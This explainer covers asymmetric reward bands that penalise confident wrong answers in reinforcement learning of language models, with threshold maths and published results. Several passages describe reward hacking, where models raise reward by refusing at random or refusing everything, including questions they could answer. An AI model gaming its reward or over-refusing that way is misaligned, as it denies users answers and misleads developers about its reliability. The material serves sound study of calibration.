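# Asymmetric reward bands against confident wrong answers in reinforcement learning of language models, and how they can be gamed

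## What are asymmetric reward bands, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they give wrong or made-up answers with no sign of doubt. Asymmetric reward bands are one way to train a model not to do this. They are used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a program scores them. Developers score a wrong answer lower than "I don't know", so a model that cannot answer a question scores higher by refusing than by inventing an answer. "Reward band" is a descriptive term for the score, or range of scores, given to one kind of response. Most papers use the terms ternary, error-penalised or abstention-aware rewards.

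### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already learned to write fluent text by predicting the next word in a huge body of documents. Reinforcement learning then trains it on questions whose answers a program can check, often mathematics problems. In each round, the training program takes a question, called the prompt, from a dataset that also holds the reference answer. The model writes several responses, which differ because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A grader then gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the reference, or a second language model that judges the response. Using only these rewards, with no explanation of why a response scored well, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters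 slightly to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable.

A common algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO judges each response against the other responses to the same prompt. It computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

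Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments). The update makes responses with above-average rewards (positive advantage) more probable and those with below-average rewards (negative advantage) less probable. Two other terms in the objective limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy of itself.

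Suppose a group of eight responses contains two right answers, five wrong answers and one "I don't know", and the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73. The five wrong answers and the "I don't know" each have an advantage of about −0.58, so the algorithm treats an honest refusal the same as a fabrication.

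### Why binary grading rewards guessing

The 1-or-0 reward in that example is common. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, trains with a verifier that gives 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Under binary grading, if the model's answer to a question has probability q of being right, answering has an expected reward of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, while refusing earns 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever q is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it earns more on average than admitting ignorance.

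Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared this with a student taking an exam that gives no credit for blanks. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. For their general argument, they imagine two models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. B scores higher on any exam with binary grading, so a developer who picks models by exam score will pick B.

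*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, includes a short proof that under binary grading, some substantive response always has a higher expected score than refusing, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof assumes that some substantive response is right. If a question has no answer, a guess and a refusal both score zero, so binary grading neither favours nor discourages guessing.

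Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never refused. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, though it made more than three times as many errors. If each error loses more than about 0.08 of a point, GPT-5-mini ranks higher. GPT-5-mini does not seem to have known less. When the prompt said that only right answers counted and told the models to make their best guess, it scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. Because the two models were trained differently, the comparison is evidence about the scoring rule but does not establish what made GPT-5-mini more cautious.

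The same paper looked at ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Those public evaluations affect a model indirectly, through what developers choose to keep. A training reward affects the model at every update and is harsher on refusals. Under GRPO with binary rewards, a refusal can never have a positive advantage because it receives the lowest available reward. On a question the model sometimes gets right, every refusal in the group falls below the mean reward and becomes less probable. On a question it never gets right, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the update changes nothing and refusals don't regain the lost probability.

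### The hallucination tax

Ordinary reinforcement learning should therefore gradually reduce whatever tendency to refuse a model started with. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this prediction in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (three from Alibaba's Qwen family, one from Meta's Llama family) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates the baseline with a separate network instead of a group average. The prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

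They then measured how often the models refused to answer three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contained mathematics word problems labelled unanswerable by people, the second contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and the third contained answerable problems that they had altered to make unanswerable. One Qwen model refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The largest relative falls exceeded 80%. After training, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set had refusal rates below 10%, and several had rates of zero. Refusal rates were modest before training, but training eliminated nearly all refusals.

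As a remedy, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems so that they had no answer, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition vague. When these replaced 10% of the training data, the three larger models refused between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable questions across the three test sets. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on the two mathematical sets (4% and 1%) and needed a mix of 30% before it refused reliably. Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by up to ten points on one set of 40 competition problems. Accuracy dropped further when more of the training data was unanswerable. At half, the Llama model's average accuracy fell from about 0.36 to 0.25.

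The remedy in this experiment left the reward binary. A refusal earned 1 if the dataset labelled the problem unanswerable. If the problem was sound but beyond the model, a refusal earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. This works for teaching a model to spot defective questions, but it gives a model no incentive to refuse a sound question whose answer it doesn't know, as in the birthday case. It also requires questions to be labelled in advance, and labels can be wrong. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites, about 13% failed.

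The other is a gap in the testing, which included no answerable factual questions. All the answerable questions were mathematical or scientific. Because the models were trained only on mathematical questions, Song and colleagues took the high refusal rate on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. That interpretation may be correct, but a model that had come to refuse all factual questions would have produced the same figures. Telling the two apart would require testing the models on answerable factual questions too.

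### What the bands are

Asymmetric reward bands change the penalty for a wrong answer instead of labelling the questions. A refusal earns the same reward on every question, and the grader needs only the reference answer. Whether the model can expect more reward from refusing than from answering then depends on how likely it is to be right.

Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the reference answer is 1931. The reward for a right answer is 1, and the penalty for a wrong one is λ.

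| Response | Example | Binary reward | Ternary reward | Reward graded by confidence (one possible design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "1931" | 1 | 1 | Up to 1, more if confident |
| Refusal | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong | "Perhaps 1934, but I am unsure" | 0 | −λ | A small loss |
| Confident wrong | "1934" | 0 | −λ | The full loss, −λ |

The ternary reward is the simplest version. It assigns each band a single point value, so a tentative wrong answer scores the same as a confident one. A reward graded by confidence turns some of the bands into ranges. The model has to state how sure it is, in words or as a percentage, and the size of the gain or loss depends on that statement. This captures more of what a reader would care about, since it is useful to be warned that a date may be wrong. It also lets the model adjust its stated confidence as well as its answer, and that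 confidence may not match how often the model is right.

With λ set at 1, the earlier group of eight has two rewards of +1, five of −1 and one of 0, with a mean of −0.375. The refusal's reward of 0 is above that mean, so its advantage rises from −0.58 to about +0.44, while the wrong answers have an advantage of about −0.73. The update now makes refusing more probable on this question and inventing an answer less probable, and the two right answers still gain the most.

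Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a scheme of this sort with GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and they varied the reward for refusing. When a refusal earned 0.3, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10.3% of questions wrong, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model with no option to refuse. Right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and the model refused 41% of the time. The same setting made a smaller model from IBM refuse every question. The test set had only around 100 questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but such a large difference between two models trained with identical rewards is hard to attribute to noise. The size of the bands determines how confident a model should be before it answers, but the effect of training with them evidently also depends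 on the model.

The idea is older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for when such a machine should decline to decide. *Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) applied a ternary reward to a question-answering system that searched a database of linked facts. The system stopped answering about four questions in ten, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 24.75% to 40.11%.

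"Refusal" also has a more familiar meaning, declining a harmful request such as one for help with a weapon. Papers often avoid the confusion by saying "abstention", though that word can cover both meanings. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts the reasons for abstaining by the query, the model and human values. The two kinds of refusal also have separate tests. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) lists SORRY-Bench for harmful requests and UnknownBench for questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Asymmetric reward bands concern only refusal for lack of knowledge, and a model that is excellent at declining dangerous requests could still invent birthdays it doesn't know.

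### Honest refusal or a way to be paid

Reward hacking can happen because a reward only approximates what developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as optimisation that moves a model towards outputs with a high measured reward but a lower true value. They say it can also happen with rewards based on checkable answers, because a grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

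A ternary reward has the same weakness. With λ at 1, a model that answers every question and gets 40% right averages −0.2 per question. If it learns to refuse exactly the questions it would have got wrong, as the designers intend, its average rises to +0.4. Refusing a random half of the questions raises the average to −0.1, and refusing all of them raises it to 0. All three changes increase the reward, but only the first requires the model's refusals to depend on what it knows.

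Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, with the scoring rule stated in each question. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

When the reward rises, the model may have changed what it prefers to do, or it may have found a way to game the reward. "Prefers" here means a lasting pattern of behaviour and assumes no theory of machine minds. In this pattern, the model refuses questions it cannot answer instead of inventing answers, still answers the ones it can, and does both on material unlike its training data.

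## How do unequal rewards decide when refusing pays?

Refusing earns more than answering when the refusal reward is higher than the average reward of an answer. That average depends on the rewards for right and wrong answers and on q, the probability that the model's answer is right. Once a developer has chosen the rewards, the better choice changes from refusing to answering as q rises past a single value, called the answer threshold.

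### The answer threshold

Let $R_c$ be the reward for a right answer, $R_a$ the reward for a refusal and $R_w$ the reward for a wrong answer. An answer is right with probability q and wrong with probability 1 − q, while a refusal earns $R_a$ whatever q is. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when

$$q R_c + (1-q) R_w > R_a$$

Subtracting $R_w$ from both sides gives $q(R_c - R_w) > R_a - R_w$. A right answer earns more than a wrong one, so $R_c - R_w$ is positive, and dividing by it gives the rule:

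$$q > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}$$

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold. It measures how far the refusal reward lies along the range from the wrong-answer reward to the right-answer reward. If the refusal reward is halfway, the threshold is 0.5. If a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer, as under binary grading, the threshold is 0. If a refusal earned as much as a right answer, the threshold would be 1 and answering could never earn more than refusing.

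Under the ternary reward (1, 0 and −λ), the threshold is λ/(1+λ).

| λ | Answer threshold | Expected reward of answering at q = 0.9 | Expected reward of answering at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | +0.45 | −3.4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | −7.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −9.1 | −79.8 |

λ is also the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong answer. At λ = 9 a model breaks even with nine right answers for each error, which is 90% accuracy. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis. It is easy to slip when converting between penalties and thresholds. Kalai and colleagues paired a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2 in their 2025 preprint, but a penalty of 2 gives 0.67. The *Nature* version has the correct figure, 3.

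A model that followed the rule perfectly would be right at least as often as the threshold on the questions it answered, because q would be above the threshold for each of them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this result and notes that it describes ideal behaviour, which a trained model may not match. A model can also meet the threshold without following the rule. If it answers only when it is 99% likely to be right, it easily meets a threshold of 0.5, but it gives up reward on every question where its chance is 60% or 80%.

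Some developers state the threshold in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements for complying with it: the model must be allowed to refuse, it must apply the threshold to its probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. When developers train with one fixed λ, the prompt doesn't have to include a number and the model doesn't have to calculate anything. Training makes refusals more likely on questions where the model's answers lose reward on average. The model still needs some internal signal that tracks q, or the refusals will spread to questions it could have answered.

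### Shifting and scaling the rewards

Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the threshold where it was, because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying all three by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the number cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Very different-looking schemes can therefore favour the same decisions:

| Right | Refusal | Wrong | Answer threshold |
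|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The literature uses all of the first four forms. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives partial credit for refusing, as in the second row, because people find "refusing earns 75% credit" easier to understand than an error penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows the third row, giving 1 − τ for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −τ for a wrong answer, where τ is the threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) adds λ to every ternary reward, which gives the fourth row when λ is 3. He and colleagues shrink all three rewards together when the threshold is high, so that huge penalties do not destabilise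 training. The size of the rewards can therefore affect training even though it does not change the threshold.

The incentive therefore depends little on whether the rewards are positive or negative. The scheme 4, 3, 0 has no negative rewards, yet it discourages guessing exactly as much as a three-point penalty. The scheme +2 for right and −1 for everything else gives no reason to refuse, despite the negative reward, because a refusal also earns −1. Under GRPO, this scheme would give the group of eight from the previous section the same advantages as binary grading. Adding a separate refusal reward of 0 raises the threshold to one third. That is still more permissive than +1, 0, −1, because a right answer makes up for two wrong ones.

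Jha and colleagues, working with medical questions, gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for a refusal. By the same calculation, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above 0.65.

Developers sometimes add a fourth reward for output in the wrong format, as Mohamadi and colleagues do by deducting half of λ. This reward does not affect the threshold as long as it is lower than the refusal reward, because a properly formatted refusal then always earns more than output in the wrong format.

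### When a model can and cannot tell questions apart

The rule treats q as a property of each question, but a model can only act on differences between questions that it can detect. Suppose that half of a set of questions have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.2. The average reward per question is then:

| Policy | λ = 1 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | +0.1 | −1.475 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
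| Answer only the half with q = 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.225 |

The first row averages the figures in the earlier table. At λ = 1 the two halves earn +0.8 and −0.6, and at λ = 4.5 they earn +0.45 and −3.4.

A model that can tell the halves apart should behave identically under both penalties. The thresholds, 0.5 and 0.82, both lie between 0.2 and 0.9, so it earns most by answering the easier half and refusing the harder one. This holds for any λ between 0.25 and 9, so a developer training such a model has a lot of room for error in choosing λ.

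If the model cannot tell the halves apart, every question looks to it like one with q = 0.55, the average of the two. Suppose it answers a share c of the questions, chosen in effect at random. Its average reward is

$$c \times (0.55 - 0.45\lambda)$$

This is proportional to c, so the best c is either 1 or 0, whatever the penalty. The model should answer everything when the bracket is positive, because each extra answer then adds reward on average, and refuse everything when it is negative. The switch comes at λ = 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. This model therefore does best to answer everything at λ = 1, including the questions it gets wrong, and to refuse everything at λ = 4.5.

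Terven and colleagues show the same thing with an identity. On their scale, the average reward equals coverage multiplied by the difference between accuracy on answered questions and the threshold. Refusing at random lowers coverage but leaves that accuracy unchanged. Refusals raise it only if they remove answers that were more likely than average to be wrong.

Most real models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose a model shows an internal signal of doubt on 80% of the harder questions and 20% of the easier ones. The model's answers are right 76% of the time when the signal is absent and 34% of the time when it is present. At λ = 1, the model should answer only when the signal is absent, which earns an average reward of +0.26 over all questions. At λ = 4.5, even 76% is below the threshold, so the model should refuse everything, including questions it would get right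 90% of the time. To benefit from answering under a higher penalty, a model therefore needs a better signal as well as more knowledge.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested at what λ a model switches from answering everything to refusing everything. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before training, about 70% of the answers it gave were right, so a model that could not tell problems apart would switch at λ = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With λ at about 0.6 or 1.9, the trained models refused only 1–3% of new problems. With λ at about 9.4, the models from both training runs refused at least 99%, including every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. Those problems were probably worth answering even at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

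At λ = 2.9, the rule predicted blanket refusal at the start of training, but the model still answered 94% of problems because training had also made it better at arithmetic. Within 40 updates, its accuracy when answering had risen past 0.75, about the threshold at that penalty, so answering had become worthwhile again. Because q changes during training, a penalty that favours blanket refusal at the start may favour answering later. Bottman and Oblomkov made only one or two runs at each penalty with one small model, but the results follow the blanket rule closely.

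Mohamadi and colleagues found more selective refusals in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard. With λ = 1, the model refused about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 10, it refused over 95% of the hard puzzles but still only about 10% of the easy ones, so it could evidently tell easy puzzles from hard ones.

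The model trained with λ = 20, though, refused every puzzle, which the threshold does not explain. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged +0.559 per puzzle, compared with 0 for refusing them all. A model of that size could therefore have earned much more than training at λ = 20 achieved. The threshold identifies the behaviour that earns most, but training does not always produce that behaviour.

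### Unknown and half-known questions

For a single question, refusing earns more than answering when the penalty λ is above q/(1 − q), the odds that the answer is right. The penalty needed to favor refusing therefore varies widely across kinds of questions.

If someone asks where an invented person was born, no birthplace can be right, so q is 0 and refusing earns more whenever its reward is even slightly higher than that of a wrong answer. For a real stranger's birthday, q is 1/365, and any λ above 1/364, or about 0.003, gives refusing the higher expected reward. Training may or may not respond to such a small difference.

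When the model has a partial chance of being right, the best decision depends on the exact ratio λ. At a 60% chance (q = 0.6), refusing earns more reward on average than answering only if λ is above 1.5, and at 80% only if λ is above 4. A penalty of 1 therefore favours answering at q = 0.6, while a penalty of 4.5 favours refusing, though both favour the same decision about the invented person.

Developers who mainly want to stop a model from inventing answers can reward refusals slightly more than wrong answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, refusing earns more on average only when the model's chance of being right is below 10%. The model can therefore still give many wrong answers to questions it only partly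 knows, since a guess with a 15% chance of being right earns more on average than a refusal.

A model that refuses every question about invented people may have learned a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9, because either would lead it to refuse them all. Testing which one it learned requires questions with intermediate values of q.

However, choosing wrongly between answering and refusing loses little reward when q is close to the threshold. The average loss is (1 + λ) times the distance between q and the threshold. At λ = 1, refusing a question with q = 0.55 loses 0.1 of a point on average, while inventing a birthplace loses a full point. A model with a rough estimate of q can therefore earn most of the available reward if its large errors are rare.

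### Outcome-based and label-based refusal rewards

The schemes described so far set the bands by outcome alone, so every refusal earns the same amount. The alternative is to label some questions "unanswerable" and reward refusal only on those, as Song and colleagues did with their altered mathematics problems.

Under this label-based reward, a correct refusal and a right answer each earn 1, and anything else earns 0. Let u be the probability that the question carries the label, judged from whatever the model can detect in it. Let s be the model's chance of being right if the question is answerable. Refusing has an expected reward of u, and answering has an expected reward of (1 − u)s. Refusing therefore pays when

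$$\frac{u}{1-u} > s$$

Because u is close to 0 for a clearly sound question and close to 1 for a problem that is obviously missing a number, the decision to refuse depends mainly on spotting defects in the question. An outcome-based reward instead teaches a model to base that decision on its own chance of being right.

The share of unanswerable questions in the data also affects when refusing has the higher expected reward, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. If a model cannot spot the defects at all, u equals that share. In that case, refusing is better wherever s is below 0.11 when 10% of the questions are unanswerable, and on every question the model is not certain to get right when half are. This may partly explain why accuracy fell further in Song and colleagues' experiment when they raised the share to half.

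Outcome-based rewards need no such labels, but the questions must cover a range of difficulty suited to the model. If the model can answer all of them, it has no incentive to refuse, and if it can answer none, refusing everything is the best policy. A dataset in which every question has an answer also gives the model no practice with false premises or missing information.

Some developers create the labels from the model's own performance. For a comparison model in *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses per question, marked the question as unknown if none was right, and trained the model to reply "I don't know" to it. This sets a very low threshold for treating a question as known, because a question with q = 0.02 will produce at least one right response in 256 over 99% of the time. The labels also reflect the model's performance before training and do not change as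 it improves.

Pan and colleagues' own method still rewards outcomes, but its refusal reward depends on the success rate in each GRPO group. With +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, they derive a refusal reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right. This leaves the ternary reward's fixed threshold of 0.5 in place, although they present it as a correction, because answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 1 − 2p exactly when p is above 0.5. The new term instead doubles the gap between the average rewards for answering and refusing. In the final version, they add the term to the advantage instead of the reward so that it does not weaken the signal for right answers. In a single training run, this version beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets.

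Developers can also combine the two kinds of data. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, 25% of which they had made unanswerable, and ordinary trivia questions. After one version of this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 78.1% of unanswerable mathematics problems, up from 5.5%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

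Both trivia results fit a threshold of 0.1. The untrained model was right on about 4% of SimpleQA questions, so refusing nearly all of them would earn more reward than answering. On TriviaQA it was right about a third of the time, and the trained model still answered around 60% of the questions. But the same training also included long answers, which earned no credit for accuracy if they contained even one unsupported claim. That much stricter reward may have caused some of the new caution, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

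## Do models trained this way refuse what they do not know?

In most published experiments, the trained models refuse more often and give far fewer wrong answers. They mainly refuse questions they would have got wrong, but they also refuse some they could have answered. How many depends on the model, the subject and the rewards.

A low share of wrong answers is weak evidence by itself, because a model that refuses everything gives no wrong answers. A fair comparison needs the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals before and after training. It also helps to know how often the model is right when it answers.

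### Factual questions with a penalty of 1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with the plain ternary reward at λ = 1 to train two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The training set was CRAG, which pairs factual questions with web pages that may or may not contain the answer. The models were then tested on CRAG and on three sets not used in training: NaturalQuestions (single facts), HotpotQA (answers that combine facts) and MuSiQue (longer chains of facts). They answered each set twice, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. The prompts told them to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain.

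The table gives the Llama model's results as percentages of right, refused and wrong answers. The binary reward in this comparison was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Test set | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with documents | 48.8 / 7.7 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 0.2 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 24.0 / 19.4 |
| NaturalQuestions, with documents | 44.9 / 4.4 / 50.7 | 59.5 / 0.0 / 40.5 | 53.7 / 21.4 / 24.9 |
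| HotpotQA, with documents | 44.6 / 6.4 / 49.0 | 62.9 / 0.1 / 37.0 | 52.3 / 32.8 / 14.9 |
| MuSiQue, with documents | 12.5 / 14.5 / 73.0 | 26.1 / 0.2 / 73.7 | 15.0 / 69.1 / 15.9 |
| CRAG, from memory | 40.1 / 15.4 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 0.0 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 45.0 / 16.3 |
| NaturalQuestions, from memory | 43.9 / 6.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 0.0 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 25.3 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA, from memory | 34.0 / 12.1 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 0.0 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 47.9 / 18.9 |
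| MuSiQue, from memory | 10.5 / 24.8 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 0.0 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 75.8 / 16.0 |

The ternary reward reduced wrong answers by at least a third in every row. Compared with the untrained model, right answers rose when the model had documents and fell by at most 2.3 percentage points when it did not. This comparison understates the loss, because training on these questions makes the model better at answering them however refusals are rewarded. The ternary model gave between 3.6 and 11.1 points fewer right answers than the binary one. The Qwen model's right answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6% averaged over the four question sets answered from memory, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

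Wei and colleagues also looked at the CRAG questions that almost none of their training methods had taught the model to answer. The ternary model refused 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while the binary model answered nearly all of them wrongly. Selecting questions with hardly any right answers automatically raises the refusal rate. But the ternary model refused only about 55% of all the CRAG questions it failed to answer correctly, so its refusals were concentrated on the hardest ones.

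A comparison with supervised training supports the same conclusion. Using a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues taught the model to refuse questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts, as Pan and colleagues did. Answering from memory, the resulting Llama model refused 46.6% of questions on average, close to the ternary model's 48.5%, but it answered only 19.9% correctly, compared with 31.0% for the ternary model.

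The two methods differed even more on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that neither had used in training. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems, while the ternary model refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. The ternary model had therefore not merely learned to refuse unfamiliar material.

When the ternary Llama model answered MuSiQue questions with documents, it was right 48.5% of the time, just under the 50% threshold. Both models scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, with and without documents, so they would have earned more by refusing every question.

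Larger models gained less because they made fewer errors to begin with. Training reduced a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on CRAG from 27.1% to 18.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average rate of wrong answers across the four test sets from 28.6% to 21.0%, without reducing either model's right answers. The choice of grader matters little here, since two other language models gave similar scores on CRAG.

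### Changing the reward for refusing

Wei and colleagues tried to improve on the plain ternary reward. In one version, they labelled questions as unknown by the same 256-sample method and gave +1 for refusing them. The average score (right answers minus wrong ones) fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. In three other versions, they added credit for good reasoning, and the CRAG score fell from 37.2 to between 35.6 and 37.0. These differences are small, so the additions probably brought no benefit. The unknown-question labels did help the binary reward, raising its average from 4.5 to 11.7, presumably because nothing else in that reward favoured refusing.

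They also varied the refusal reward, as Jha and colleagues did with multiple-choice medical questions. In both experiments a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so each refusal reward implies a threshold: the probability of being right above which answering earns more on average than refusing.

| Model and questions | Refusal reward | Answer threshold | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
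| Llama 8B, CRAG with documents | Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| | −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 4B, medical | Before training | – | 65.4% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 0% | 39.3% |
| | −0.25 | 0.38 | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 55.7% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |
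| IBM Granite 2B, medical | Before training | – | 44.8% | 6.6% | 48.6% |
| | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 50.8% |
| | −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4% | 7.0% | 46.4% |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the refusal reward increases refusals and reduces wrong answers in all three models. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but their scoring rule favours that result because it counts right answers minus wrong ones, which is the reward that the model trained with a refusal reward of 0 learned to maximise. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, at +3.1 per 100 questions compared with −1.6 for the model trained with 0.

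The medical results are less encouraging. With a refusal reward of 0, the Qwen model's wrong answers hardly changed, while its right answers fell by almost ten points, so it scored lower than the untrained model on the very reward it was trained on. This could be chance, since the test had only about 100 questions, but it gives no evidence that the model learned to refuse the questions it would have got wrong. With a refusal reward of 0.3 there is better evidence, because the share of its answers that were right rose from 71% to 82%.

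The answer threshold may explain why the two medical models reacted differently. Before training, 48% of Granite's answers were right, so if it could not tell which questions it would get right, it would do best to refuse every question once the threshold exceeded 0.48. Its refusal rate rose from 7% at a threshold of 0.38 to 78% at 0.50. The Qwen model was right 71% of the time, so even at a threshold of 0.65, answering every question was still better than refusing them all.

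On competition mathematics, by contrast, Granite refused too little. Before training, it refused only 0.03% of the problems, or about one in 3,300. GRPO can make refusals more likely only if the sampled responses include one, and most groups of eight would contain none. After training with a refusal reward of −0.25, the model got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong, and never refused.

To get the model to start refusing, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of problems correctly, refused 39% and got 26% wrong. This version avoided eight errors per hundred problems but lost 31 right answers, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error matters almost four times as much as getting a right answer.

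### Separate models for different penalties

Most of these experiments used a single penalty or a narrow range of penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues, who call their method Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each value of the penalty λ. On the logic puzzles described earlier, the model trained without a penalty solved about 84% and got about 15% wrong. At λ = 1, the model solved 77.5%, refused 19.5% and got about 3% wrong.

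They repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard competition mathematics and a 1.7-billion-parameter one on medical questions. The table again lists right, refused and wrong answers.

| λ | Answer threshold | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 0.1 / 11.4 | 50.1 / 0.0 / 49.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 31.9 / 46.2 / 21.9 |
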